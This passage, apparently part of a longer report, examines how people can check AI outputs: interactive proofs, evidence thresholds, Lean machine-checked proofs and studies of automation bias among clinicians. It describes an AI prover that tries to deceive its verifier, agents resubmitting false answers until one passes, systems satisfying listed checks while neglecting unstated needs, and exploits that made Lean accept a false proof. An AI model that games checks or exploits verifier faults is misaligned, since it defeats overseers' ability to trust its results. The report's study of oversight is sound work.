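Neither group could correct every error in time. When a prescription has already caused harm, for example, compensation is the only remedy left. Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), preserves the right of patients who suffer physical harm to seek any remedy under laws that the agreement does not waive. That clause gives no such assurance to patients whose only loss is money, such as those who paid for months of the wrong cream.

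## The case for requiring answers that a weaker judge can check

Some computer scientists would rather catch a wrong answer before it harms a patient than compensate her afterwards. They would require the system to supply something its user can test. The user doesn't have to judge as well as the system or know how it works. For example, if an AI system says that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 times 97, anyone with a calculator can check the multiplication, however the system found the factors.

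Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency. The user decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or the argument for it, without looking inside the model. Zhang and colleagues take their criterion from Fok and Weld, who argued in 2024 that AI help improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify.

A benefits office could apply the idea without any mathematics. Its system might refuse a claim because the claimant earned 1,200 dollars in March and the limit is 1,000. An official can check that by comparing one payslip with one rule. An approval is harder to check because the claimant has to meet every condition, as with the timetable without clashes. Much of the theory is about answers of this second kind.

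### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have studied the general problem since the 1980s as "interactive proofs". A powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, usually chosen partly at random, then accepts or rejects the claim.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she did. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. After ten correct answers, she has excellent grounds to believe that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

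*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) defines two ways a procedure like this can fail. The verifier makes a completeness error if it rejects a true claim that the prover has argued for honestly, and a soundness error if it accepts a false one. Any limit on soundness errors has to hold even when the prover chooses its answers to deceive. In the example with the balls, the chance of a completeness error is zero and the chance of a soundness error is one in 1,024. The paper applies such protocols to proofs by language-model agents, and for six families of tasks it keeps the chance of a soundness error below one in eight million.

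Soundness appeals to anyone who oversees AI because it doesn't depend on the system's honesty. But the classical theory assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power and that the verifier is a computer program that never makes a mistake. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols in which an honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computing time, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the problem. The verifier is still a program, but it consults people on a small fraction of the judgements that the task involves. The protocols treat those human judgements as correct by definition, so they offer no protection when the people are wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead make a person the verifier and allow for her mistakes.

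### What a passed check is worth

In their model, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim that is either true or false. In each round she chooses something to check, the language model supplies the details, and she carries out the check. If a check fails, she rejects the claim. She also rejects it if she runs out of rounds, so a rejected claim is not necessarily false.

Two numbers describe each check. The first, *q*, is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim when she carries it out correctly, whatever the language model answers. The second, *c*, is a lower limit on the chance that she carries it out correctly. She catches a false claim if she makes no mistake and the check exposes the fault, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most:

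$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q)$$

If a check exposes half of all false claims and the judge carries it out correctly 98 per cent of the time, a false claim passes at most 51 per cent of the time. This limit assumes that every mistake she makes lets a false claim through.

One pass is weak evidence, so she combines several. She starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by *q̄* after every pass. With a *q̄* of 0.51, each pass nearly doubles the value. Before the review, she sets δ, the highest chance of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate, and she accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/δ. If δ is 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. The value is about 15 after four passes and about 29 after five, so she accepts after the fifth.

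Zhang and colleagues' first theorem states that this rule keeps its promise. For every false claim, and for every strategy the language model might use:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{claim is false})\le\delta$$

The proof treats the evidence like a gambler's money. She starts with one dollar and in each round either loses everything or has her money multiplied by 1/*q̄*. On a false claim, her chance of winning a round is at most *q̄*, so on average she gains nothing. Her chance of reaching 20 dollars is therefore at most one in 20, since otherwise she would come out ahead on average. The rounds don't have to be independent, and the language model may adapt its answers as it goes. But the limits on *q* and *c* must hold in every round, whatever has happened before.

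To judge how likely a claim with an evidence value of 20 is to be true, the reviewer also needs to know how often the model is wrong, as with the cancer alarms. Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 claims are false, and that she accepts 5 per cent of the false ones and 90 per cent of the true ones. On average, she accepts nine true claims and four or five false ones, so about two-thirds of the claims she accepts are true, not 95 per cent.

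The second theorem concerns true claims. An honest language model can still give a useless answer, so let *a* be a lower limit on the chance that its answer is good enough to check. If a review without any mistakes would reach the threshold within *K* rounds, then:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{claim is true})\ge\prod_{m=1}^{K}a_m c_m$$

The right-hand side multiplies the chances that both parties do their part in each round. If the language model answers adequately 99 per cent of the time and the reviewer still checks correctly 98 per cent of the time, she will accept a true claim after five rounds at least 86 per cent of the time. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to one in a million, she needs 21 rounds. The guarantee for true claims then falls to 53 per cent, because each extra round is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

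The limit on false acceptances sets the minimum length of a review, and the limit on false rejections sets the maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, any length from 2 to 11 rounds satisfies both. There may be no length that satisfies both, for example when the reviewer makes too many mistakes. If her total time is fixed, a longer review leaves less time for each check, which makes mistakes more likely.

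The guarantee covers one review of one claim, and a revised answer starts a new review. The risk of accepting a false answer therefore grows when an AI agent keeps trying until something passes. If an agent submits 14 false versions and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being accepted, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one is about 51 per cent.

### A timetable and a matrix

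How well the method works depends mostly on how good the checks are. In the earlier example, an AI claims that its conference timetable has no clashes. The organiser might list 50 requirements, such as no overlap between Lee's keynote and panel. In each round she draws one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. We assume for simplicity that she makes no mistakes.

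If the timetable breaks one of the 50 requirements, each draw has a 49 in 50 chance of missing it. The chance that *n* draws all miss it is (49/50)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only after 149 draws. Even if she never drew the same requirement twice, she would have to check 48 of them to get the chance below 5 per cent. She would do better to check all 50 once and know for certain.

Random draws work much better when there are many errors. If the timetable breaks ten of the 50 requirements, 14 passes are enough. But the organiser doesn't know how many requirements a bad timetable breaks, and if it breaks only one, 14 passes will miss it 75 per cent of the time.

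Zhang and colleagues' own figures are worse because they allow for mistakes. In their example, ten sessions produce 100 requirements, and the organiser has time for 20 checks, each of which she does correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. She would need 332 passes. If she mostly followed up her own suspicions and kept a one in five chance of a random draw in each pass, she would need 1,663, because only random draws have a known chance of finding a clash. With so many opportunities for mistakes, the second theorem guarantees practically nothing for a perfect timetable. In practice, she should let a simple computer program compare all the entries.

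Their other example has a much better check. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose a language model multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices, *A* and *B*, and gives the answer *C*. The reviewer can check it with a test that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. She tosses a coin for each column of *C* and adds up the columns for which it lands heads. She then adds up the same columns of *B* and multiplies *A* by the resulting column. If *C* is correct, this product equals the sum of the columns she chose from *C*. The test doesn't require her to multiply *A* by the whole of *B*.

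If *C* has a wrong column, the coin flip for that column determines whether its error enters the total. The errors in the total might add up to zero with the column included or with it left out, but not in both cases. The test therefore exposes a wrong answer at least half the time, even if only one of the 400 numbers in *C* is wrong. In the timetable, a single clash showed up in only one draw in 50.

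Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with multiplying the matrices in full. The reviewer must accept at most 5 per cent of wrong answers and at least 90 per cent of right ones:

| Review | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Right answers accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2 per cent | 93.8 per cent | No |
| Five Freivalds tests | 3.3 per cent | 91.1 per cent | Yes |

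Full multiplication would expose every wrong answer if the reviewer did it correctly, but she is assumed to do so only 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent for each of the smaller tests. She might accept too many wrong answers with four tests and reject too many right ones with six.

Nobody has measured these reliabilities on people. The full multiplication also meets both targets, at 3.4 and 96.6 per cent, when Zhang and colleagues halve the mental load they assume for it. The example shows that splitting up a review can help, but not that it helps real reviewers. The reduction in arithmetic is more certain and grows with the size of the matrices. For 20-by-20 matrices, five tests take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 for the full product. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, they take about 30 million, compared with 2 billion.

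The PCP theorem extends the trick to formal proofs of any kind. It shows that someone can rewrite a proof so that any error spreads through much of the text, and a checker who reads only a few random symbols will then catch it at least half the time. However, a computer can usually read the whole proof. One reader commenting on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post about machine-checked mathematics on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests that software called Lean has made the PCP theorem unnecessary for checking proofs.

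### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013. A person or an AI writes out a proof in Lean's formal language, including the small steps that mathematicians normally skip. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from those axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

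Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work machine checking can save. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a mathematician's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to fix it. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a complete proof in Lean, based on a simplified version of Wiles's. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean's kernel checked every step of it, though it is too long for any person to read carefully.

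AI has also produced machine-checked proofs of new results. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of switches can be arranged to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names settings for three switches, at least one of which must hold. With *n* switches, there are 2ⁿ arrangements to try. According to the hypothesis, better methods could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor, so the time needed would grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero.

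To refute it, someone has to beat that rate for every such *c*, however small. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), Anthropic's method does so with a running time of:

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so it falls below *cn* for large enough puzzles, whatever the value of *c*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its own proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. The hypothesis had stood for more than 25 years, and hundreds of papers relied on it.

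These proofs are the strongest real examples of people checking a system that surpasses them. Specialists had failed to find a refutation, but anyone with the files and a computer can confirm that the steps are valid. They don't need to trust OpenAI, know how its model works or follow the argument.

People who rely on a proof checker still have to trust it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof, short enough to fit on one screen, that Lean marked as correct. The security company's researchers had found an operation on text for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers. They used the mismatch to derive a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The fake proof depended on an extra axiom that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code, not on an error in Lean's kernel. A user who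 asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel can have faults too. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the developers fixed one in July that a malicious program could have exploited to get a false theorem accepted. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends stronger precautions for high-risk cases, including proofs from unaligned AI. A user can also run the proof through separate checking programs, since different programs are less likely to share a fault. These precautions serve the soundness requirement, because a capable system trying to deceive its users would look for such faults.

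### Whether it is the right theorem

A correct proof is of little use if it proves the wrong theorem. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that a conference timetable has no clashes, and the AI defines a clash as two overlapping sessions in the same room. The proof checker Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the timetable still has one speaker presenting in two rooms at the same time.

On a forum for Lean users, Hernández distinguishes a proof that exploits the software from a theorem that isn't the one people wanted (Rute and Hernández, 2025). One commenter on the blog Computational Complexity thinks a wrongly coded statement is the more likely failure, because faults in Lean seem to matter only when someone sets out to exploit them. Another points out that a user who can't read Lean doesn't know what the AI has proved.

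Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that, according to Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The results fill 249 pages, and each comes with a Lean proof that a machine can re-check (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). Someone who relies on those proofs can skip the written arguments but still has to read the formal statements. For a famous theorem, even this step can be partly automated. Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved the same statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's main public library contains. A new theorem may have no trusted statement to compare against, so someone has to read its statement and every definition it uses.

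The definitions can be long. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) presents a result about random 3-SAT puzzles. Language models developed the argument and wrote the Lean proof. The formal version has to specify, for instance, that each condition names three different switches. According to the paper, only human inspection can confirm that the formal definitions match the model its author had in mind. A theorem about running time also needs definitions of a computer and a single step. If the definitions let a computer try every arrangement of the switches in one step, it would be easy to prove that a fast method for 3-SAT exists, but the proof would be worthless.

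*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) explains that the Exponential Time Hypothesis has more than one formal version. A suitable method for each value of *c* is enough to refute the original, even if every value needs a different one. Refuting the uniform version requires a single method that works for all values. One method with the running time given above refutes both. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's formal Lean proof certifies a slightly slower method than its paper describes. The slower method is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but the faster figure relies on the written argument.

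The theorem only describes what happens as puzzles grow without limit, so it would also be a mistake to take the refutation to mean that computers will soon solve such puzzles faster. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that methods of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2 to the power 6,000 switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older, weaker hypothesis remains plausible and can support similar arguments, so the refutation doesn't remove every limit that researchers had derived from the refuted hypothesis. Lean can't check which of these interpretations is right, because none of them is part of the theorem.

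In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting an infinite speed. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees that the proof is correct. The official prize problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them resolves it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that OpenAI proved the two in which an outside force may act on the fluid. The fluid in the proof starts at rest and would stay at rest without that force. Whether a moving fluid can break down by itself is therefore still an open question, although the proof is correct and the official wording allows it.

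A checked proof also doesn't give people understanding. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that mathematicians had studied the six-dimensional sphere since 1947 without settling whether it has a certain structure. A researcher at Anthropic used Claude to show that it does, in a paper of nearly 100 pages that he agreed was badly written. Someone at OpenAI then proved a version of the statement in Lean. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said the Lean proof was making his colleagues confident in the statement, but that they had only begun to digest the original proof and work out how it relates to the Lean one.

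According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, Russell Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the refutation and explain the thinking behind it, and he worries that people may be left mainly to verify what AI discovers. Impagliazzo formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, and the two of them and Ryan Williams are leading a group examining OpenAI's proof. His objection resembles the one about the medical student who copies a perfect system, and it matters most to someone who wants to use the new ideas elsewhere.

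### Where checking runs out

Most questions have no decisive test like Lean. A reviewer can still question the system, but the result depends on what she knows. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which one language model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer, without prescribed checks or an evidence threshold. On 198 difficult science questions, the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, accepted 67 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and only 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct.

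*Trust but Verify* (2026), which first reported these runs, attributes the collapse to the questioner's lack of knowledge. A stronger pair did better on the harder test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37 per cent of its wrong ones. These results come from AI models, all now well behind the best, rather than from people, so they are weak evidence about human reviewers. But anyone who has to judge a plausible argument that she can't test faces the same problem. One attempt to help her is debate, in which a second AI system argues for the opposite answer.

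Splitting an argument into small steps doesn't always help a weaker judge check it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of a longer argument. The judges spotted some bad arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined verdict was unreliable. Unlike a step in a Lean proof, which is either valid or not, a step in an argument about a patient's treatment may be reasonable in one context and wrong in another.

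A check may also test something other than what matters. A doctor could confirm that a guideline recommends furosemide for swollen feet without learning that the 87-year-old woman's other drug could be causing the swelling. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that confirming that a source contains a claim doesn't confirm that the claim is true. Checking the budget and the cited experiments would not test the judgement about which of the laboratory's two lines of research is more promising.

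Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the facts. For example, a benefits office's system could show that a stricter rule would have stopped 40 frauds last year and refused 10 honest claimants. An auditor with the outcomes of those cases can check both numbers, but choosing the rule is still a political decision. If the system proved that it satisfied a formal definition of fairness, people would dispute the definition instead.

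The list of requirements can also be incomplete. A timetable might meet all 50 of the organiser's requirements and still put the only two talks on heart failure at the same hour, because nobody had thought to forbid it. A person drawing up the timetable might have avoided this without being told, but training an AI system to pass the listed checks gives it no reason to do so. A more capable system may also find more ways to satisfy the list while neglecting everything else. The organiser can add requirements to prevent such problems, but only for those she notices.

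An operator can still require checkable answers for part of a decision. A bank's system could list the debts and income it used and show how it applied the lending policy, and a clerk could check each item against the records. The bank would still have to rely on the system's track record for the prediction of whether the applicant will repay.

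## Whether reviewers notice when a system is wrong

When nobody can test an output directly, organisations often ask someone to read it and block it if it looks wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how well people do this, usually by giving them a machine that sometimes fails and counting how often they go along with it. People accept many errors that they would have avoided on their own. But they can do better overall with an imperfect machine than without one, and most experiments can't show which effect is larger in ordinary use.

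### From flight simulators to hospitals

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid, which announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

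On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it overlooked 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen. Yet they got 88.67 of the 100 events right overall, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

Excessive trust doesn't explain these errors well. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but the students who used it guessed only about 81 per cent. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither working in pairs nor an on-screen reminder to verify each instruction helped. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not affect how many events they missed.

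Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both experts and novices show automation bias, and Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also describes "looking but not seeing", in which people open information that contradicts the machine but fail to take it in.

Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early medical research in 2012. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decisions and followed the system's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a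 quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on mammograms, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

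| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. It would be unfair to call all of this bias. By a common rule of thumb, ten successes in a row suggest a success rate of about 92 per cent, so the radiologists had some reason to follow the product, although it was then right only 70 per cent of the time.

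Smaller studies have compared the same readers with and without AI. Sánchez describes one in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels of the brain. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times, but 30 readings per group are too few to prove that false alarms don't affect them.

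In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, more experienced doctors followed less of the incorrect advice. They also kept their own wrong diagnoses less often when the advice was right, so they weren't just more resistant to advice. In these medical studies, expertise seems to help most when doctors can examine the same image and form their own opinion. It may help much less with an unfamiliar disease or a prediction that nobody can check by looking.

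### The trial with ChatGPT

Language models can give a doctor a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

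Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, for a total of 264 cases. They could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for half of the physicians, and left the recommendations unaltered for the other half. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

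Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. According to the trial's registration in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against them, choosing the best one and proposing sensible next steps. The score measures both the quality of participants' reasoning and whether they reached the right answer.

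Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given erroneous recommendations in half of their cases scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 9.1 to 18.9 (8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). For the single best diagnosis, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points.

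The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points, and probably by more among the physicians who consulted ChatGPT. This is a large effect, given that the physicians had just taken a course on evaluating such answers and were free to ignore them.

As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison and doesn't show that the course was useless. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also tested no remedy. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw signals of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than others.

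### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A confident but mistaken note from a colleague may do the same. If so, the trial measured the harm of bad advice in general, and its results give no particular reason to worry about machines.

The trial can't settle this because both of its groups received advice from ChatGPT. It would help to add a third group that gets the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under the name of an experienced colleague. If those physicians did just as badly, the AI label would not be the cause. A fourth group, given no recommendations, would show how much the wrong advice worsened physicians' performance. A complete design would also give some physicians correct advice under the colleague's name, to test whether people trust colleagues more regardless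 of whether the advice is right.

An older experiment used part of this design. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

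Inaccurate advice made diagnoses much worse in both groups, and it made no significant difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but that didn't stop them following it. Like Skitka's students, they had a lower opinion of the machine than their behaviour suggested.

About 28 per cent of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, and another 28 per cent were right both times. Gaube and colleagues describe the first group as susceptible and the second as critical. But if every radiologist had a 50 per cent chance of resisting each piece of inaccurate advice, 25 per cent would be wrong twice and 25 per cent right twice. With only two such cases per radiologist, the experiment can't show that some radiologists are much more susceptible than others.

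These results support the reply, at least for short written advice on X-rays. They don't establish that a modern chatbot has the same effect as a colleague, because a chatbot can also answer questions and defend its mistakes. The timing of advice differs too. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague, whereas software often shows its answer first. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, even experienced clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion.

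Whether the doctor would have believed a colleague too makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If people trust machines too much, warnings about AI might help. If any early suggestion sways reviewers, an operator would do better to ask for a reviewer's opinion before showing her the output. Even if AI advice does no more harm than a colleague's, a hospital may need stronger precautions for it, because one faulty system can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors.

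### When results contradict the system

A reviewer who can't spot an error in a single case might still learn from outcomes that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

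The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. Physicians nevertheless treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56 per cent of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest.

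The second experiment involved 118 physicians and a drug that had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Physicians still gave the drug to 78 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They wrongly believed that the drug worked and that the labels showed which patients were more sensitive to it.

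Part of the problem is that the physicians' own choices shaped what they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 highly sensitive patients and 17 others. About 19 of the highly sensitive patients recovered, as did about 12 of the others. The recovery rates are the same, but someone who counts recoveries instead of comparing rates will conclude that the drug works better for highly sensitive patients.

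The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it may seem. With 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would make the recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six. A physician who assumed the AI had been properly tested could reasonably have kept believing in a moderate difference between the groups. Vinas and colleagues did not tell participants how well the AI had performed, and they acknowledge that participants who followed it may have been deferring sensibly under uncertainty.

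That defence works less well for the useless drug. The average physician in the second experiment saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, which is usually enough to rule out a large benefit. Some may have misunderstood the scale and reported how many treated patients recovered, which would explain an answer close to 70. But a real doctor who overlooked the untreated patients would make the same mistake and keep prescribing the drug.

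Physicians who considered the AI more reliable or had a more positive attitude to AI were not significantly more influenced by its labels. In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues gave members of the public the same kind of false labels without saying they came from an AI, and found much the same pattern. This again suggests that people rely on classifications in general, not just those from machines. The experiments had no group of physicians who worked without labels, so they can't show how much the labels added to the ordinary difficulty of learning from 60 patients.

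Some systems have failed without their users noticing. A commercial model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez reports that a study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians may have realised that many alerts were wrong, but nobody treating individual patients could count how many cases the model had missed.

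### Using good advice too little

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside ordinary resources scored 76 per cent, and those with ordinary resources alone scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent.

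So the physicians had access to much better answers than their own but gained little from them. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not examine why. GPT-4 is now an old model, and physicians have since had more practice with such tools. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that benefits may be larger when physicians are trained to use AI.

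The trials by Goh and by Qazi suggest that simply telling physicians to trust AI less, or more, would be a poor remedy. Both groups lacked a way to tell good advice from bad. Less trust would have helped Qazi's physicians on the three flawed cases but lowered their scores on the others. Goh's physicians would probably have gained from more trust, because the model was right far more often than they were.

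There is still little evidence from actual clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A computer program could not tell notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

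This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weak evidence of whether physicians notice errors. If the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions as the physicians, the physicians' notes would look alike even if they had copied it. If they had ignored it altogether, they would have rejected its good advice as well as its bad advice.

People may also behave differently in a test than at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms from a collection with far more cancers than usual. AI support lowered their sensitivity by 7 per cent and raised their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, by 28 per cent. Even without AI, they caught more cancers and raised more false alarms than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. In the Swedish trial with about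 106,000 women, AI support raised sensitivity. The studies used different software in different ways, but the contrast is a good reason not to predict the effects in a clinic from an experiment with unusually many cancers or errors.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer can catch a system's error only if she would have reached the right answer on her own, so regular use could make review worse by eroding her skill. In the one direct study of this in medicine, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

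According to Sánchez, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, so the patients examined without AI after it arrived may have differed from those examined before. A six-month study also can't show whether a loss of skill lasts.

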